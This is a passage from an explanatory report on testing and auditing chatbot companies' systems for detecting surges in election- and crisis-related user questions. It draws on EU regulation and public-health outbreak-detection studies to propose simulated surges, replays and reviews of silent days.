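European voters also ask chatbots for advice. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot advice in the October 2025 election. In *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the civil liberties group Liberties describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's 2026 election. Both had trouble matching some sets of political views to the right party, and Liberties concluded that neither gave reliable guidance.

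The EU's Digital Services Act has the most direct rules on elections and crises. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess how their services could harm elections, public security or people's mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require them to examine and address their own part in it. The Commission's non-binding 2024 election guidelines recommend that AI answers about voting rely on official sources where possible.

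The Act dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and doesn't mention chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine, but its provider has these special duties only if the Commission designates the service.

The EU's AI Act covers chatbots more directly but deals less with events. It requires companies to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but a general chatbot isn't intended for that. Neither law specifically requires a company to track changes in what users ask or to test its chatbot's answers every day.

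## Testing the system before it is needed

If a monitoring system catches four of the first five real shifts, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. A company would need dozens of events to narrow that range much, but US general elections come only every two years. Attacks and disasters differ so much in size, speed and language that detecting one is weak evidence that the system will detect the next.

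Health departments have the same problem when they test outbreak detection methods. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 studies. Many of the studies that relied on real outbreaks had only a few, and researchers often couldn't tell exactly when an outbreak had begun.

The usual solution is to simulate an outbreak and add its cases to a department's real daily counts. The counts still contain the real weekday patterns, holiday effects and reporting errors, and the researchers know when the simulated outbreak started and how large it was.

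### 310 simulated outbreaks in Seattle

Jackson and colleagues used data on visits to nine emergency departments in and around Seattle. They chose four syndromes with different average daily counts: respiratory illness (60), influenza-like illness (35), asthma (10) and hospital admissions for pneumonia (2).

They modeled the outbreaks on the shapes of five historical epidemics, including an anthrax release, an Ebola outbreak and two measles outbreaks. They stretched or compressed each shape to last between one and 32 days and gave it 5 to 50 extra cases in total, which made 310 different signals. They tested each signal in each syndrome with a start date on every second day of 2004, for a total of 226,920 tests.

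The researchers compared C1, C2, C3, two exponentially weighted moving averages (EWMAs) and a regression model. The regression used three years of history and had terms for the weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend. Before adding any cases, they set each method's threshold so that the method produced alerts on 1% of days.

| Rule | Simulated outbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| C1 | 34% |
| C3 | 36% |
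| C2 | 39% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.4 | 41% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.9 | 45% |
| Regression model | 54% |

Even the best rule missed nearly half of the outbreaks. With 50 extra cases, the largest size, the regression detected 77% of outbreaks and C1 detected 53%. The same number of extra cases was easiest to detect in a quiet series. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks in the pneumonia series but only 28% in the respiratory series.

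The shape of an outbreak made little difference to whether a rule caught it, with a significant effect only for C1, but rules tended to catch an outbreak sooner if most of its cases came early. The length of the outbreak mattered more. The regression caught a one-day doubling of influenza-like illness, with 35 extra cases, 84% of the time, but this fell to between 55% and 74% when the same 35 cases were spread over two days.

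Detection appeared to improve again for some of the longest outbreaks, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to chance alerts. At a false-alert rate of 1% a day, chance alone would produce at least one alert during 28% of 32-day outbreaks. A company can remove this effect by running each test with and without the added surge and counting only the alerts that the surge caused.

### A disagreement with New York

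New York City's health department later ran a similar test, described in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. The department's staff added 300 simulated citywide outbreaks to real counts and allowed each rule to fire on 5% of days. Holt-Winters, a forecasting method that continually updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, performed best. The table shows the share of one-day spikes that three of the rules caught.

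| Rule | Small spikes | Medium spikes | Large spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | 30% | 65% | 95% |
| Modified C2 | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| Regression model | 0% | 45% | 75% |

The regression clearly beat C2 in Seattle, but in New York C2 did at least as well for every size and shape of outbreak. The New York study attributes this to its two changes to C2. One of them, a minimum standard deviation of 1, can hardly have mattered, since even the steadiest series had a standard deviation of 42. A difference between the two studies' regressions seems at least as likely a cause. New York's was fitted to only 56 days of data and included a curved trend, which could rise along with a slow outbreak.

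The study's summary also doesn't match its detailed results. The summary gives overall detection rates of 19% for Holt-Winters, 15% for the regression and 13% for C2, but the detailed results work out to about 49%, 32% and 40%. Whether the regression or C2 detects more depends on which set is right.

The one-day spikes are the most informative part of the test because a rule firing at random on 5% of days would catch only 5% of them. The same rule would hit a 15-day outbreak 54% of the time, and New York's longest outbreaks lasted 15 to 32 days. C2 caught only 30% to 50% of these long outbreaks. It probably scored below random firing because real alerts tend to bunch together.

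Both of those studies compared their rules at a fixed alert rate, but Yang, Park and colleagues (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting*, left the rules at their software's default settings. Their best CUSUM had a sensitivity of 77%, compared with 31% for Holt-Winters, but it also raised alerts in about 19% of weeks without an outbreak, compared with 1.5% for Holt-Winters. In the New York comparison, where both methods had the same alert rate, Holt-Winters ranked first and the CUSUM last.

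### Adding a surge to chatbot data

A chatbot company can run the same kind of test on its own counts:

1. Take at least a year of daily counts for one topic, language and country, along with the total number of conversations.
2. Choose the surge's size, shape and starting date, and draw each day's extra conversations at random around the intended number.
3. Add them to both the topic's count and the total.
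4. Run the alarm rule one day at a time, so that earlier days of the surge enter the baseline as they would in real use.
5. Repeat the test from many starting dates.

Sampling and classifier errors must shrink a test surge as they would a real one. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 extra conversations add fewer than four to a daily sample of 35,700. A classifier that recognises 90% of them would find about three.

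The company should report sensitivity separately for each size of surge and each language. Jackson and colleagues found surges easiest to detect in small series because they added the same number of cases to every series, but a surge in a language with few conversations is usually small too. If a topic averages four conversations a day and doubles, a rule with a 1% false-alert rate will detect the increase only about 28% of the time. The same rule would almost never miss a doubling of the 182 election conversations in the September sample.

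Timeliness should be measured separately from sensitivity, because rules with similar sensitivity can first fire several days apart, as they did in the 2009 hepatitis A simulations by Watkins and colleagues. Averaging the delay over only the surges a rule caught is misleading, because a rule that catches only enormous surges will look fast. Reporting the share of all surges caught by the end of the first, third and seventh days avoids this problem.

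The company can measure alerts per week by running the whole system on a year of counts with no added surge. It should then add a surge and count the alerts reviewers get, since a single event can set off alerts on dozens of related topics. Positive predictive value is less useful here because it depends on how many surges the tester adds. In New York it never exceeded 6%, but each two-year series contained only one simulated outbreak and roughly 36 days of other alerts.

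Adding numbers to a count tests only the alarm rule. To also test the classifier and the reviewers, the company can put invented conversations into the sample without telling the reviewers. A few senior staff need to know, so that nobody reports an invented bomb threat to the police. The company should remove the invented conversations from its baseline afterwards.

### Three surges to build

The spike and climb tests below use the September election series, which has a mean of 182, a standard deviation of 27 and a fixed alarm line at 263. The misuse test uses a million fully screened conversations, of which 5,100 are about elections and 20 break the rules.

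| Test | What to add | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One-day spike | 120 conversations on one day | The system averages or waits for too long |
| Two-week climb | 8 conversations on day 1, 16 on day 2, and so on up to 112 on day 14 | The baseline rises with the surge |
| Hidden misuse | 44,900 ordinary election conversations and 20 violations on one day | Alerts follow traffic instead of misuse |

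The daily rule catches the one-day spike about 91% of the time. A rule that checks weekly totals, also with a threshold three standard deviations above baseline, catches it about 10% of the time, and a rule that waits for a second high day almost never does. The test can also reveal a badly chosen time zone. If the company counts days in UTC and half of an evening surge falls on the next day, the daily rule catches it only about 40% of the time.

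*An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* uses a two-week climb, in which the expected number of extra cases grows by the same amount each day. It spreads them over neighbouring postcodes in proportion to their usual counts, and a company could do the same with states. By day 14 the series is 62% above normal, yet C1's typical score stays near 1 and C2's near 1.5, far below the alarm threshold of 3. With a fixed baseline and no random noise, the EWMA described earlier would raise an alarm on day 7 and the CUSUM on day 8.

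The company needs to run this test twice, with and without the 20 added violations, to see whether the alarm can detect misuse hidden in a surge. Suppose the misuse classifier finds every violation but also wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary election conversations. It flags 25 conversations on a normal day, so the alarm is set at 40. The surge in ordinary conversations raises the number to 70 on its own, and the added violations raise it to 90. The alarm goes off both times, so reviewers can't use it to tell whether misuse has risen.

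If a second check removes the false matches, the count becomes 20 without the added violations and 40 with them, and the alarm threshold becomes 33. The alarm then catches the added violations about 85% of the time and almost never fires without them. The conditional rate would fall from 0.39% to 0.08%, hiding the rise.

### Replaying past events

A company can also feed the logs of a past election or disaster into the system one day at a time. This replay includes the real slang, mix of topics and automated accounts that a simulated surge may lack. It should use only the data that staff had on each day, because including counts that arrived later would make the system look faster than it is.

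Thresholds tuned on one election may not suit the next. Election use roughly doubled in Anthropic's 2024 figures and rose tenfold in its 2026 figures. Differences in measurement may explain much of that gap, but a company could easily see such a contrast in its own records. If it tuned its forecast on a doubling, a tenfold rise in use by ordinary voters would trigger an alert. If it tuned on a tenfold rise and the next election only doubled the count to 364, automated accounts could add 1,400 conversations to the sample without pushing the total above the forecast.

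Trying many settings makes this worse. If a team tries 50 independent rules that each fire at random on 5% of days, there is a 92% chance that at least one will fire on the day the event began. The team might keep that rule and believe it works. Fifty versions of the same rule would be less independent, but the best of them would still look better on this event than on the next.

The company should therefore test its thresholds on events that it didn't use to set them. New York's health department fitted its models to data from 2007 to 2009, then tested them on simulated outbreaks added to data from 2010 and 2011. A chatbot company could tune its system on the states that held primaries in May, test it on those that voted in June, and record the final thresholds before November. It should also check how often those thresholds trigger alerts in ordinary weeks. Jackson and colleagues warn that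 the thresholds that produced alerts on 1% of days in their data might produce a different rate in other data.

Replays also favour events that somebody noticed at the time. Watkins and colleagues point out in their 2006 review that if an old outbreak went unrecorded, researchers will count an alert about it as false. A new system can therefore score worse in a replay for detecting events that the old one missed.

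### Reviewing days without an alert

Reviewers who examine only alerts can find out how many were false, but not how many real shifts the system missed, so they also need to check days without an alert. Software can pick topics and days at random, mix those that caused an alert with those that didn't, and hide which is which. For each topic and day, two reviewers can then read a sample of the conversations, look at that day's news, and decide independently whether there was a shift worth an alert.

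A small random check can detect only frequent failures. If reviewers examine 60 silent days and find no missed shifts, the true share of silent days with a missed shift could still be as high as 5%. A company with 1,000 series has 30,000 series-days a month, so 5% would mean about 1,500 missed shifts.

Reviewers can find missed shifts more efficiently by concentrating on serious topics and on counts just below the alarm line. Suppose 600 series-days in a month fall just below the line, and reviewers find three real shifts in a random sample of 60. That suggests the system missed about 30 shifts among the 600. If it caught 30 real shifts in the same month, its sensitivity is probably no better than 50%, since it may have missed others further below the line.

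User complaints and news reports provide another way to estimate sensitivity. If they reveal 20 real shifts and the system had caught 12 of them, its sensitivity is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. This estimate is probably too high, because the system and these reports are both most likely to pick up the largest events.

All of these methods still require judgement. Watkins and colleagues found evidence that experts differ over what counts as an outbreak, so some studies required several experts to agree. A company should record how often its reviewers disagree. If they disagree on a third of cases, a change in measured sensitivity from 60% to 65% means very little.

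### Signs of a failing system

Some failures show up in daily use. If every topic's count rises together, the service may be busier. But if each conversation has only one topic, the topics' shares of conversations must add up to 100%, so they can't all rise. If they seem to, the software has probably divided by the wrong total or counted a conversation twice.

Alerts that follow model releases suggest that the system is detecting changes to the product. Suppose a company makes 12 releases a year. The three days after each release add up to 36 days, or about 10% of the year, so about 10% of alerts should fall on them. If 30% do, the baseline probably needs a term for releases, or the new models are changing how the classifier labels conversations. Reviewers should still read these alerts, because a new model can also attract new kinds of misuse.

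A long period without alerts can be mistaken for a sign that the system is working. With 1,000 series and a 1% daily false-alert rate for each, a company expects ten false alerts a day. If these alerts were independent, a day with none would happen by chance about once in 22,000 days, so even one such day is a reason to check that the counts are arriving. A single series with the same rate has about a 5% chance of producing no false alerts for 300 days. If the system's thresholds are very strict, the company can add a large artificial surge every week and confirm that an alert reaches someone.

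Outsiders may also find a problem first. Eight days before the midterms, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported on 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The companies may already have known about some of the errors. After any such report, a company should look for its earliest internal record of the problem. If there is none, staff need to find out whether the system had no suitable topic or test question, the sample was too small, the threshold was too high, or a reviewer closed the alert.

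### What companies have published

No AI company appears to have published an exercise, outside audit or after-event review of its monitoring for shifts in users' questions. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI's election team focused on preventing its models from behaving in a rogue way and users from breaking its terms. The existence of such a team doesn't show how quickly it would notice a surge.

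Anthropic's account of the 2026 midterms comes closest to an after-event review. It reports that more people used Claude than during any previous US election, and it examines what they asked and how that changed as the vote approached, but it doesn't test whether alerts caught the shift. Anthropic's election safeguards update describes tests of the model's answers and its use of web search. In 2026, Anthropic also gave outside researchers access to study how people use Claude, and a similar contract would suit an audit of its alerts.

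A useful review would disclose:

- how many series the company monitored, and in which languages and countries
- the number of alerts per week before and during the event, and the share that were real
- the time from the start of each shift to the first alert, and from the alert to a response
- the share of test surges the system caught, by size, shape and language
- the shifts it missed, and who found them
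- any thresholds that staff changed during the event, and when they changed them back

The main objection is that attackers could use these details to avoid triggering an alarm. The company can reduce this risk by publishing after the event, giving results for broad groups of topics, and showing exact thresholds only to auditors. Seattle's health officials, who also had to consider deliberate attacks, published far more. They reported that the best of their six rules caught only 56.5% of simulated outbreaks patterned on the airborne release of a biological weapon.
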